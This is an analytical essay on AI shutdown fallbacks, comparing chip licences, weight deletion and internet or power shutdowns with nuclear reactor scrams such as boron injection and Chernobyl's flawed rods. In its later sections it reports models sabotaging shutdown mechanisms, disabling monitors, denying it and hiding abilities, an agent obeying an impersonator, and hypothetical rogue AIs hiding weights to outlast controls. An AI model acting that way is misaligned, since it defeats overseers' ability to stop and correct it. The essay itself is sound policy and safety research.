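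*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes controlling data-centre chips remotely through a security module that manufacturers would build into every high-performance AI chip. The module would let a chip operate only if it had valid, up-to-date software and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically.

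Digital signatures are the usual way to check such a licence. The process might work like this:

1. The module sends the issuer its chip's identity number and a fresh random number.
2. If the issuer approves, it returns a licence containing both numbers and a time limit, signed with a secret key.
3. The module checks the signature against a public key stored in the chip. The random number stops the owner from reusing an old licence.
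4. The module counts down the time limit and blocks the chip if no new licence arrives before the end.

The issuer can stop a chip by not renewing its authorization. An owner could block a stop command by unplugging a cable, but unplugging it would not prevent the authorization from expiring. Scram valves, which open when the power fails, are fail-safe in the same way.

The length of a licence determines how long a chip can keep running after the issuer stops renewing. Suppose that licences expire at evenly spread times and that chips renew them only at the last moment. With 30-day licences, the last chip takes 30 days to stop, and a 12-hour fault at the issuer would stop fewer than 2% of healthy chips. With one-day licences, every chip stops within a day, but the same fault would stop half of all healthy chips. If chips renewed halfway through each licence instead, every chip would keep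 running through an outage of up to half the licence's length.

CNAS designed the system mainly to enforce export controls, for example against a smuggled chip or an owner who refuses a legally required check. Using it against a rogue model is harder, because the issuer has to know which chips the model is on or else stop many chips that aren't running it. CNAS also proposes special hardware that would let owners prove facts about what their chips were doing, such as how much computing a training run had used, without revealing their data. If a similar proof could show that a chip was not running the rogue model, the issuer could keep renewing licences for owners who supplied it.

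### How close the technology is

CNAS estimates that leading firms could build adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. Many of the parts already exist. Apple uses on-chip mechanisms to keep unauthorised software off iPhones, and Google uses them to check remotely that chips in its data centres have not been compromised.

Barnett and colleagues are less optimistic. They rate hardware-enabled restrictions as low in technological readiness, a grade they give to ideas that have no working prototype or whose important features are undefined. They give their highest grade to monitoring and restrictions applied by the data centre itself. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, also found that engineers had done little to scrutinise the mechanisms in policy proposals.

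An operating licence is hard to enforce largely because it has to resist the chip's owner, who can take the chip apart. Existing security features are designed to protect a customer who wants them to work, and CNAS acknowledges that commercial versions are not typically built to resist the owner. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including governments, as an open challenge. One later design would put thousands of small security blocks on each chip, each checking the licence separately, so that disabling one would leave the others still enforcing it.

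CNAS suggests introducing the system in stages. Manufacturers would start with firmware updates (changes to the built-in software) for exported chips, then make chips that visibly show tampering, and later chips that resist it. Even the finished system would leave gaps, because older chips would lack the new hardware and the proposal mostly exempts consumer devices, where the hardest copies of a model to find might be running.

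### A lapsed licence and a destroyed chip

When a licence lapses, the chip stops working but is not damaged. The issuer can renew the licence after a false alarm, or after investigators have removed the rogue model and the owner has accepted new conditions. A chip that destroyed itself, perhaps by burning out internal fuses, could never run anything again, including the rogue model.

Restarting a data centre costs far more if its chips have been destroyed than if their licences have only lapsed. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each of which cost $30,000 and earns $2 an hour. If the licences lapse by mistake for a day, the owner loses about $4.8 million in revenue. If the chips destroy themselves, replacing them costs $3 billion, about 600 times as much, and the data centre also stands idle until the new ones arrive.

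Destroying chips would do more to prevent a restart than a licence check alone if the owner was likely to find a way around the check. A hostile government with a warehouse of smuggled chips could keep trying for years, but chips that burned out at the first sign of tampering would end the attempt. Destruction would add much less against a rogue model in an ordinary company's data centre, because the owner also wants the model gone and can erase the disks before the issuer renews the licence.

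Destroying the chips would also not be an independent backup if the module that checks the licence triggered the destruction, because one fault in that module could disable both safeguards. Cutting the data centre's power would be more independent.

### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opposed built-in disabling functions in its 2025 post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, calling them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia's chips are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems as well as AI data centres, so an attacker who gained control of a universal off switch could do enormous damage. Nvidia argues that good security relies on several layers of protection, and that a kill switch creates a single point of failure.

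Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but gave the government a way to read them. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and Nvidia argues that its mere existence undermined users' confidence. Nvidia also rejects the comparison with remote erasure on phones, because that feature is optional and controlled by the phone's owner.

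Nvidia had commercial reasons to oppose kill switches, since few foreign customers would want chips that Washington could switch off. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches*, its statement also responded to suspicions in China, where the internet regulator had summoned the company to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chips.

CNAS argued that its system needs neither secret monitoring nor an insecure back door. Buyers would know about the licence, much as they do with commercial software. In a later paper, CNAS (2024) cited Apple's Secure Enclave, a module that lets only legitimate operating systems run on a device, as an example of hardware control that protects the customer.

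This is a good answer to the charge of secrecy, but it doesn't remove the single point of failure. Someone who stole the key to a remote off switch could turn chips off, while someone who stole a licensing key could only keep chips running that the issuer wanted to stop. To turn chips off under licensing, an attacker would have to block renewals until the licences ran out, which gives the issuer time to respond. Requiring any two of three independent issuers to approve each licence would protect against one stolen key and keep chips running if one issuer failed.

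A rogue AI would have its own reasons to attack the licensing system. After OpenAI's July incident, designers would have to assume that a capable model might try to take over an issuer's servers. A foreign hospital or bank would also worry that the US government might withhold renewals in a trade dispute, and better engineering cannot resolve that worry.

### Congress is considering tracking

The Chip Security Act, the main American bill on the subject, would help officials find chips but not disable them. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling to China. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

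Within a year of taking effect, the committee's version of the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a mechanism for reliably checking whether someone had illegally diverted them (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The Commerce Department could choose among several methods, including periodic inspections. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that an owner who can predict an inspection can move the evidence first.

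Another option is a location ping, in which a chip answers a signal from a computer at a known place. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, a Senate version of the bill would require built-in location checks within 180 days. Tamper prevention would first be studied for a year, and officials could then require it within another two years.

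The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, recalled Nvidia's staff privately telling him that of course they could do it. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

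In mid-November, senators were considering the bill and two other chip-security measures for the annual defence bill, and Rehman expected the final text in December. Even if it passes, a regulator who located a rogue model's chips would need someone on site to switch them off.

### RAND's three options for a model that has spread worldwide

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers a much worse emergency, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens human well-being and the survival of the US government. Vermeer looked only at global measures that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice, so the study excludes cutting power to particular data centres.

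| Option | Effect on the AI | Damage to everyone else | Vermeer's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A countering AI | Might take over its computing power or delete its copies | The least of the three, unless the new AI also escapes control | Relatively more promising, but highly speculative |
| Internet shutdown | Would hinder its spread and coordination without deleting it | Severe harm to finance, public safety and other essential services | Very difficult, and unlikely to be complete |
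| Electromagnetic pulse | Might destroy its hardware, but the extent is highly uncertain | Massive damage to power and communications, and a risk of nuclear war | Probably not viable |

The countering AI could take two forms. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the machines the rogue AI uses and consume the computing power it needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. The hunter would have a large advantage, because its operators could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal computing power from scattered machines. But restrictions tight enough to keep the countering AI under control might make it lose. A built-in off switch for the vermin has a similar drawback, since the rogue AI might find and use it.

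Vermeer examines three ways to shut down the internet. The first would disrupt the routing system, which networks use to share routes to each block of addresses. If all the largest providers withdrew their routes together, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of those providers are outside the United States, and automatic monitoring might undo the change.

Attacking the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, looks easier. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them are based in the United States. Other servers keep copies of the records, so most name lookups would keep working for about a day. People would then struggle to find anything online, but an AI could store the numerical addresses. The attack might therefore hinder human responders more than the AI.

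Vermeer thinks it would be impossible to physically disconnect the whole internet in time. The world has more than 600 active or planned submarine cables and over 1,000 exchange points where networks meet. Disabling the top 10 to 20 exchanges and key groups of cables could disrupt a large majority of traffic, but satellites and private cables would still carry some. Whichever method they used, responders would have to find and delete the remaining copies of the model without the internet to coordinate their work.

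A nuclear weapon detonated high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can create a field of 50,000 volts per metre. This would induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long, potentially enough to destroy small components. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the field tenfold, reducing the voltage in the same wire to about 50 volts. Large computing centres may be among the better-shielded buildings, and nobody can measure the real effect without detonating a weapon.

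Each detonation would also produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. To cover a tenth of the world's 150 million square kilometres of land would take

(0.1 × 150,000,000) / 100,000 = 150 detonations

Nuclear detonations meant to disable chips with electromagnetic pulses would have to be spaced out so that the atmosphere could recover between them. Other nuclear powers might mistake the first few for an attack and retaliate. The pulses could also cripple the electricity grid while leaving shielded robots or stored backups intact, which would hurt people more than the AI.

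Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work against an AI that has spread this far, and that governments should focus on preventing the situation and agreeing on plans with other countries in advance. The study is exploratory and doesn't estimate any option's chance of success, but it gives specific reasons for doubt. Barnett and colleagues also mention shutting down parts of the power grid and using electromagnetic weapons, but only as last resorts for further research.

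### Quick resets and deliberate escalation

A response plan needs milder steps before anyone considers disabling chips or networks, and a way to decide which responses should be automatic. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases that decision on whether an AI is working against its operators.

In an accidental loss of control, AI systems might react to one another faster than people can follow, as trading programs do in a sudden stock-market crash. For these cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which automatically separate the systems and allow a quick reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall sharply, and nuclear reactors have a similar emergency shutdown, called a scram. If a circuit breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected.

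In an adversarial loss of control, the AI adapts to whatever its operators do. Officials would escalate deliberately, with more senior people approving each harsher step, and keep every measure in place until they had confirmed that the threat was gone. Gruetzemacher sorts the measures into three classes:

| Class | What it disrupts | Automatic, for accidents | Deliberate, against an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
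| 0 | At most one data centre | Kill switches and required human approvals | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems |
| 1 | Important computing or network infrastructure | National emergency shutdown of AI systems | Cutting off networks and computing power |
| 2 | Critical infrastructure on a wide scale | Generally unsuitable | Shutting down power and production |

Class 2 measures are generally unsuitable to automate because one false alarm could be catastrophic. Gruetzemacher allows a possible exception if people might lose the ability to act at all, but only with an extreme threshold.

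It may be hard to tell an accident from an adversary early on, and the framework leaves detection for later work. A crew that mistakes a hostile AI for an accident might reset the system too soon. Chip licences could help because they suit both kinds of response. They could lapse automatically for a few hours while staff investigated, and officials could extend the lapse if they found an adversary.

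A network shutdown keeps an AI stopped only while the network stays off. If officials restore the networks before they have removed every copy of the AI, the emergency starts again. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that splits its weights among many people's home devices and leaves behind a small program that reads the news. When reports show that governments are relaxing their controls, the program reassembles the model.

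### When the public pays for the restart

A utility pays to clear boron from its own reactor, and OpenAI paid for its own research pause in 2026, but most of the cost of restarting after a network or power shutdown would fall on people who had never used the model. Suppose that a national internet shutdown costs $10 billion a day and stops a rogue AI within hours, but investigators then need 30 days to check that no copy remains. Keeping the internet off until they finish would bring the total to about $300 billion, nearly all of it incurred during the check.

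This division of costs weakens a developer's reason to prevent the emergency. A company that expected to pay the $300 billion would spend heavily to keep its weights secure. But no company could pay for a long national blackout, so even strict liability would leave much of the cost with the public. American officials deciding on a shutdown might give too little weight to the harm that disabling the domain name system would do abroad, because people there can't vote them out. They might also wait too long because they fear the harm at home.

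Gruetzemacher's rule is to use a class of measures only when the incident would do roughly as much damage as the measures would. If a country has stored food and medicine and its hospitals have backup power, a shutdown does less harm, so its leaders can justify one sooner. Barnett and colleagues similarly want any halt to AI development to preserve the technology's benefits where possible and to be reversible once safety is assured.

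Reversing a shutdown might still be unsafe if officials could never be sure they had found every copy of the model. Gruetzemacher says the surest remedy would be to leave the networks off indefinitely or replace the equipment that had been connected to them. Either step would in effect permanently disable other people's computers, and Gruetzemacher doubts governments would take it unless the incident had already come close to threatening humanity's survival.

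## What the cases share and where AI differs

The fallbacks in nuclear plants and AI systems range from a tank of boron to a national internet shutdown, and their restart penalties range from a delay of about a day to the loss of the machine. This table compares eight of these fallbacks.

| Fallback | What stops the system | Different means from the layer before? | Who triggers it | Restart penalty | Who bears it |
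|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boron in a boiling water reactor | Boron in the water absorbs neutrons | Yes, no rod has to move | An operator, or a circuit at some plants | Days of cleaning | The plant's owner |
| Gadolinium in a CANDU | Gadolinium in the moderator absorbs neutrons | Yes, with its own sensors and logic | A circuit | Up to a day and a half, mostly for xenon | The plant's owner |
| Boron beads in a gas-cooled reactor | Solid absorber fills channels in the core | Partly: it needs no gas pressure, but it needs sound channels | An operator | Unknown, perhaps the reactor | The plant's owner |
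| Seawater at Fukushima | Water removes decay heat (the rods had already stopped the reaction) | No, the same fire engines pumped fresh water | The site superintendent, with pressure from Tokyo | Probably the reactor | TEPCO |
| Pausing an AI model | Its copies stop running or lose their users | Often no, because one monitor may serve every stop | The developer, sometimes on a government's orders | Days or weeks, mostly for repairs and review | The developer and its users |
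| Deleting the weights | Nobody can start new copies | No, if staff use the same accounts | The developer | The model, unless someone retrains it | The developer and its users |
| Letting chip licences lapse | The chips stop working | Yes, it acts below the software | Whoever issues the licences | Lost computing until renewal | Chip owners, including some who never ran the model |
| Shutting down the internet | Copies lose contact with one another | Yes | Governments | Huge losses for as long as it lasts | The public |

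Giving a fallback a larger restart penalty does not make it more independent of earlier layers. Gadolinium shares the least with the layer before it, and its penalty is one of the smallest. Seawater probably left TEPCO's reactors unusable, but it went through the same hoses as the fresh water, so its only advantage was a larger supply. Deleting an AI system can likewise rely on the same mechanisms as the shutdown method it is meant to back up.

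The restart penalty affects whether a machine or a person triggers the shutdown. Engineers automated gadolinium injection, which delays restart by about a day, and left most of the steps with larger penalties to people.

### When to use a fallback

Someone who already has a fallback should use it when

p × e × L > R

Here p is the chance that the danger is real and the earlier layers have failed, e is the chance that the fallback works, L is the loss it would prevent, and R is the restart cost.

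Take an invented example in which an AI system might cause a loss of $1 trillion. The fallback has a 20% chance of working and costs $5 billion to recover from. Its operators should use it when p is above 2.5%:

$5 billion / (0.2 × $1 trillion) = 0.025

If the fallback were certain to work, the threshold would be only 0.5%. Operators need stronger evidence to trigger a less reliable fallback, because they are more likely to incur the restart cost and suffer the loss anyway.

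Waiting for that evidence can raise the threshold. Suppose that while staff investigate, p climbs from 1% to 5%, but the model spreads and e drops from 20% to 5%. The threshold is now 10%, so p is still too low to justify acting. The staff would have done better to set a trigger in advance that allowed for the delay.

R should include only what the operators could still save. For a Fukushima reactor whose core had already melted, R was close to zero, so almost any chance of helping justified injecting seawater.

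Lowering R does not guarantee that people will act. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, describes how a man's clothing caught in an escalator at a Boston-area station in February 2026 and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, although an escalator is easy to restart. He died ten days later. Airline pilots must abandon a landing if their approach is unstable, but they do so in only about 3% of such approaches. A small restart penalty removes one reason for delay, but others remain, such as uncertainty about whose job it is to act.

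### When to install one

Whether to build the fallback at all depends on how often it would help and how often it would go off by mistake. It is worth having when

f × q × e × L > s × R + K

Here f is the number of emergencies a year, q is the chance that the recoverable layers fail in any one emergency, s is the number of false or malicious activations a year, and K is the yearly upkeep. The NRC staff's 1983 comparison of manual and automatic boron injection had much the same form.

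To continue the invented example, suppose that an emergency occurs once in ten years (f = 0.1) and the recoverable layers fail in one emergency in 100 (q = 0.01). The fallback goes off wrongly once in 100 years (s = 0.01) and costs $20 million a year to maintain. The yearly benefit is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.2 × $1 trillion = $200 million

and the yearly cost is

0.01 × $5 billion + $20 million = $70 million

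The fallback is worth installing, with $130 million a year to spare. The rule leaves out the restart cost after real emergencies, which would add at most $5 million. But the result is sensitive to the inputs:

| Changed assumption | Yearly benefit | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | $70 million |
| The fallback works 7% of the time | $70 million | $70 million |
| Emergencies happen once in 100 years | $20 million | $70 million |
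| Recoverable layers fail in one emergency in 1,000 | $20 million | $70 million |
| Wrong activations happen once in 28 years | $200 million | About $200 million |

The fourth row also implies that making the recoverable layers ten times as reliable would by itself prevent $900 million of expected losses a year, more than four times what the fallback prevents. A developer with a limited budget should first see whether it can do that.

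The value of e is easy to overestimate because it has to be the chance that the fallback works after everything else has failed, and whatever defeated the other layers may defeat this one too. A deletion command might succeed in every drill and still have an e near zero against a model that has taken over the administrator accounts.

The frequency of malicious activations may be the hardest input to estimate, because an attacker chooses when to trigger the fallback. Perez cites an AI agent that took orders from a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges. If outsiders could trigger a $5 billion fallback that easily, an estimate of one activation in 28 years would be far too optimistic.

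Nobody has good figures for f or q either. Perez had two AI models classify about 1,400 cases from a public database of AI harms and kept the 1,213 in which AI was central. In roughly 80% of those, nothing stopped the system. That share is not an estimate of q, because the database collects harms and may omit emergencies that staff ended in time. Many of the cases also involved deepfakes or fraud rather than a model that its operators were trying to shut down. Developers can therefore use the worked example to find out which numbers matter, but not as a forecast.

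The rule also counts everyone's gains and losses, while a developer may count only its own. If a developer expected to bear a tenth of the $1 trillion, its benefit would be $20 million a year and its cost $70 million, so it would not install the fallback. A network shutdown has the opposite problem, because people who never used the model would pay for a false alarm.

### What a recoverable layer would do instead

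Now suppose the developer could install a recoverable layer with the same upkeep and the same 20% chance of working, but restarting after a shutdown would cost $50 million instead of $5 billion.

| | Permanent layer | Recoverable layer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefit | $200 million | $200 million |
| Yearly cost | $70 million | $20.5 million |
| Net benefit | $130 million | $179.5 million |
| Use it when p is above | 2.5% | 0.025% |

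The recoverable layer is better by about $50 million a year. Staff could also use it on a hundredth of the evidence, so they would use it sooner and it would probably work more often. To match it, the permanent layer would need an e of about 25% instead of 20%.

Permanence might provide that advantage by preventing the model from returning. If r is the chance that a model stopped by the recoverable layer later returns and causes the loss, that layer prevents only (1 − r) × $200 million a year. The permanent layer does better when r is above about 25%.

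That is a high threshold for weights in good storage, but a developer could first stop the model recoverably, wait a month and then delete the weights. If the developer caught 95% of false alarms during that month, mistaken deletions would cost about $2.5 million a year instead of $50 million. Deletion would then break even if it removed a risk of return of only about 1.25%, assuming that it added no upkeep and that the lost model was worth little after a real emergency. The threshold would be higher if investigators still hoped to get evidence from the weights.

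So a permanent step looks poor as an emergency brake and better as a later decision about a model that has already stopped.

### A scram that could raise the power

Both rules assume that a fallback either helps or does nothing. But the emergency shutdown in the Soviet RBMK, the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, could briefly increase the reactor's power instead of reducing it.

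The RBMK used boiling water as its coolant and relied mainly on graphite, its moderator, to slow neutrons. The water therefore acted largely as a neutron absorber. More steam meant less water in the core, which could raise the reactor's power and produce still more steam.

The control rods had a related problem. Most had a graphite section, called a displacer, below the absorber. When operators withdrew a rod, the displacer kept water from filling the space the absorber had left, which increased the rod's effect on reactivity. According to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the displacer of a fully withdrawn rod sat in the middle of the 7-metre core with 1.25 metres of water below it. When the rod started down, the graphite pushed that water out of the bottom of the channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity rose in the lower part of the core until enough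 absorber entered from above.

The rods were also slow. They took 18 seconds to insert fully, while those in an American boiling water reactor cover 90% of the distance in three seconds.

How dangerous this was depended on how many rods were already partly in. Operators tracked this with a reactivity margin, expressed as an equivalent number of rods, and the rules required at least 15. A Soviet commission, whose 1991 report the IAEA reprinted, gives the results of calculations made after the accident:

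| Reactivity margin | Effect of a scram |
|---|---|
| About 30 rods | Strong reduction in reactivity |
| About 15 rods | Weak reduction during the first six seconds |
| 7 rods | Increase in reactivity during the first eight seconds |

On April 26, 1986, the crew at Chernobyl's Unit 4 were running an electrical test at low power. They had withdrawn nearly all the control rods to keep the reactor running as xenon built up. The reactivity margin was below the equivalent of 15 rods, but the control room had no convenient display of it, and the crew did not know that it affected the emergency shutdown. The emergency rods began entering the core just before the power surge that destroyed the reactor.

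The IAEA's advisers concluded that the rods were "probably a decisive contributory factor", but that nobody knows for certain what began the surge. The pumps were also slowing, so less water was flowing through the core, which would also have raised the power. The advisers thought it hardly mattered whether the scram was the final step, because the flaw existed and could have caused the accident.

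Engineers had known about it for more than two years, since start-up tests in late 1983 at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's Unit 4 itself. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants about the problem and promised changes, but did not make them. The belief that the dangerous conditions would never occur seems to have been widespread.

Concern about losing the plant's power supply had influenced the design of this system before any operator had to make a decision. According to the design documents, rapidly inserting the rods in response to an emergency signal was unacceptable where the plant supplied a large share of the local grid's power. In most emergencies the system was to lower the power in a controlled way, dropping all the rods only if the plant lost its electricity completely. The Soviet commission objected that the designers had considered the needs of the grid instead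 of nuclear safety.

After the accident, engineers replaced the rods with ones that left no water column at the bottom, and cut the insertion time from 18 to 12 seconds. They also added 24 fast rods that act in less than 2.5 seconds.

To allow for this kind of fault, let d be the chance that triggering a fallback causes a loss as large as the one it should prevent. The rule for using it becomes

p × e × L > R + d × L

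In the invented example, a d of 0.5% doubles the threshold from 2.5% to 5%. The value of d matters even more for the decision to install, because a false alarm would now put a healthy system at risk. If d were above 1.3%, false alarms alone would use up the $130 million surplus.

An AI fallback could itself do harm. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent diverts electricity to its own computing and brings down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent would not restart the plants, and cutting its power could destroy logs that engineers need. A shutdown might also disable a model that is still doing essential work. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, but the governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

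Engineers found the RBMK's flaw because they could test a scram and then restart the reactor. A developer can rehearse deletion on a decoy file to check whether the command works and who can send it, but if it deleted the real model to see what happens to everything that relies on it, it could not then restore the model. A recoverable stop can be tested on the real model because the developer can restart it afterward.

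### Deletion does a different job from boron

Arguments for a permanent AI fallback often draw on nuclear reactors, where operators keep a backup neutron absorber that makes restarting expensive. In both cases, the backup should work differently from the main shutdown system, and operators may hesitate to use it because of the cost. But in a reactor that cost is a side effect of stopping the reaction, whereas a permanent AI fallback would prevent a restart by design.

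Boron is valuable because it stops the reaction without the control rods having to move. The days of cleaning afterward are an unwanted side effect, which CANDU designers largely avoided by using gadolinium. Plants would prefer a form of boron that stayed in the water until the crew chose to remove it and then came out in minutes.

Deleting an AI system's weights mainly provides hold-down, which means keeping the system off once it is shut down. The difficulty of restarting is therefore the benefit, and deletion would be worthless if it were easy to undo. Boron's history supports having a backup that works by different means from the main shutdown system, but it provides little evidence on whether that backup should be irreversible.

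The guaranteed shutdown state that Canadian reactor operators use during long maintenance is a closer parallel to deletion. It keeps the reactor securely shut down but allows it to run again later. The AI equivalent would be sealed storage of a model's weights.

### A reactor stays where it is

An AI agent differs from a reactor in two ways. A reactor crew knows where the core is, and one company normally controls both the control rods and the boron.

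Perez lists six places where someone could halt an AI agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Different firms often control them. If the model's provider cuts off the agent, its program may keep carrying out instructions it has already received. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, so stopping any one of them would have left the rest in contact.

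Perez examined 40 laws, policies and company frameworks and found binding requirements for stopping AI in only seven. None covered the servers, the chips or the power supply, and none provided for stopping AI at several places at once. A fallback that depends on such coordination would start with a low e, however well it was engineered.

Because AI models can be copied, it is hard to disable one permanently and even harder to prove that no copies remain. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a small cluster to run. A government that deleted every copy of a dangerous model might have no way to convince its rivals that it had done so. Barnett concludes that avoiding training such a model would be much cheaper than containing it afterwards.

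*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives a reason to think copying might matter less. Developers can make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each task. If this extra computing accounted for most of the cost, a thief who stole the weights would avoid the cost of training but would still need a great deal of hardware to use them at the developer's scale.

These two arguments concern different dangers. A thief who wanted to run a million agents would need data centres, which investigators could look for, but one who wanted help with a single weapon might need only a few chips and some time. Deletion before a theft protects against both, but it improves most on good storage in the second case, where one stolen copy is enough.

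### A reactor does not anticipate its safeguards

The control rods at Browns Ferry stopped before they were fully inserted because water had nowhere to drain, whereas an AI model might fail to stop because it had worked out that its operators were about to shut it down.

Perez reviews experiments on whether AI models resist shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97% of runs for certain models. Some did so even after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Most models were more likely to resist when that instruction was in the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that take priority over a user's requests. The situations were artificial, and the models often suspected a test. In a benchmark of ordinary, harmless tasks, models resisted shutdown in about 16% of cases,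 among the lowest rates for any misbehaviour measured.

Models have also disabled the systems that monitored them, denied doing so afterwards, and concealed their abilities during tests. This affects p as well as e, because staff may be estimating the danger from evidence that the model has altered.

This doesn't mean the stop has to be permanent. As Perez points out, a model only produces output, and a separate program turns that output into actions. This program is conventional software, so staff can revoke its credentials or cut its connection whatever the model writes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's own reasoning, with steps that escalate from slowing and pausing to isolation and then full termination. Even if an agent had administrator access, staff could stop it with a separate power switch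 and restart it later.

One proposal would use a model's ability to anticipate. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) suggests building an AI whose main goal is to shut itself down. Its developers would keep the off switch out of reach inside a restricted environment, so a weak system would do useful work instead, while a system capable of breaking out would press the switch. Similarly, extra steam in a boiling water reactor reduces the power without anyone having to act. But nobody knows how to give a model such a goal reliably, and the developers would also have to refrain from building a stronger system after the shutdown.

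Industrial plants sometimes face sabotage too. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software, later named Triton, that attackers had written to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. It was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Reactor engineers can treat sabotage as a separate problem from a stuck valve, but this may not be possible for an AI system that might resist shutdown, because the malfunctioning system may also be the saboteur.

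### The best reply on each side

Supporters of a permanent fallback can answer that deleting a model takes one good decision, while a recoverable stop lasts only if everyone who later controls the stored weights keeps refusing to use them. If the chance of a wrongful restart were 1% a year, the cumulative chance over 30 years would be 26%, just above the break-even figure in the invented example. Conitzer notes that people may be tempted to keep enjoying an AI's benefits instead of telling it to shut down, and the same temptation would give them a reason to restart a stored model.

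Their best example is a laboratory that hostile forces are about to seize. The attackers may soon control its passwords, locks and guards, and they would have the skills and chips to run the model. Staff might have only minutes to destroy the weights, so they could not wait a month.

Opponents can reply that this case calls for destroying only the copies within the attackers' reach. If an encrypted copy survived abroad, and enough people holding shares of its key were also abroad, the laboratory could protect the model without losing it. Opponents can also argue that deletion would help least in the emergencies people fear most, when every recoverable stop has failed. The likely reason for that failure is that copies are running outside the developer's control, and erasing the developer's own files would not affect them. It would also remove the best means of predicting what the escaped copies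 might do. The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill before Congress, would require developers to preserve the weights when officials order a stop.

Opponents may also doubt that the recoverable layers would fail as often as supporters assume. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) contends that the usual arguments that malfunctioning AI agents would be hard to shut down need substantial further assumptions and evidence to support fears of an existential catastrophe. Thorstad also finds that technical solutions tend to reduce a model's performance heavily. If q is much smaller than 1%, the case for any further layer, permanent or not, is weaker.

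Supporters could accept much of this and still argue that L is large enough to justify the fallback. If the loss were $100 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the fallback in the example would break even with an e of only 0.07%. But a larger L also makes a recoverable layer more valuable and magnifies the harm from a fallback that goes wrong. It therefore strengthens the case for another layer without showing that the layer should disable the system permanently. To show that, supporters need to describe a realistic emergency in which the developer can still reach every copy that matters but cannot keep any of them safely.
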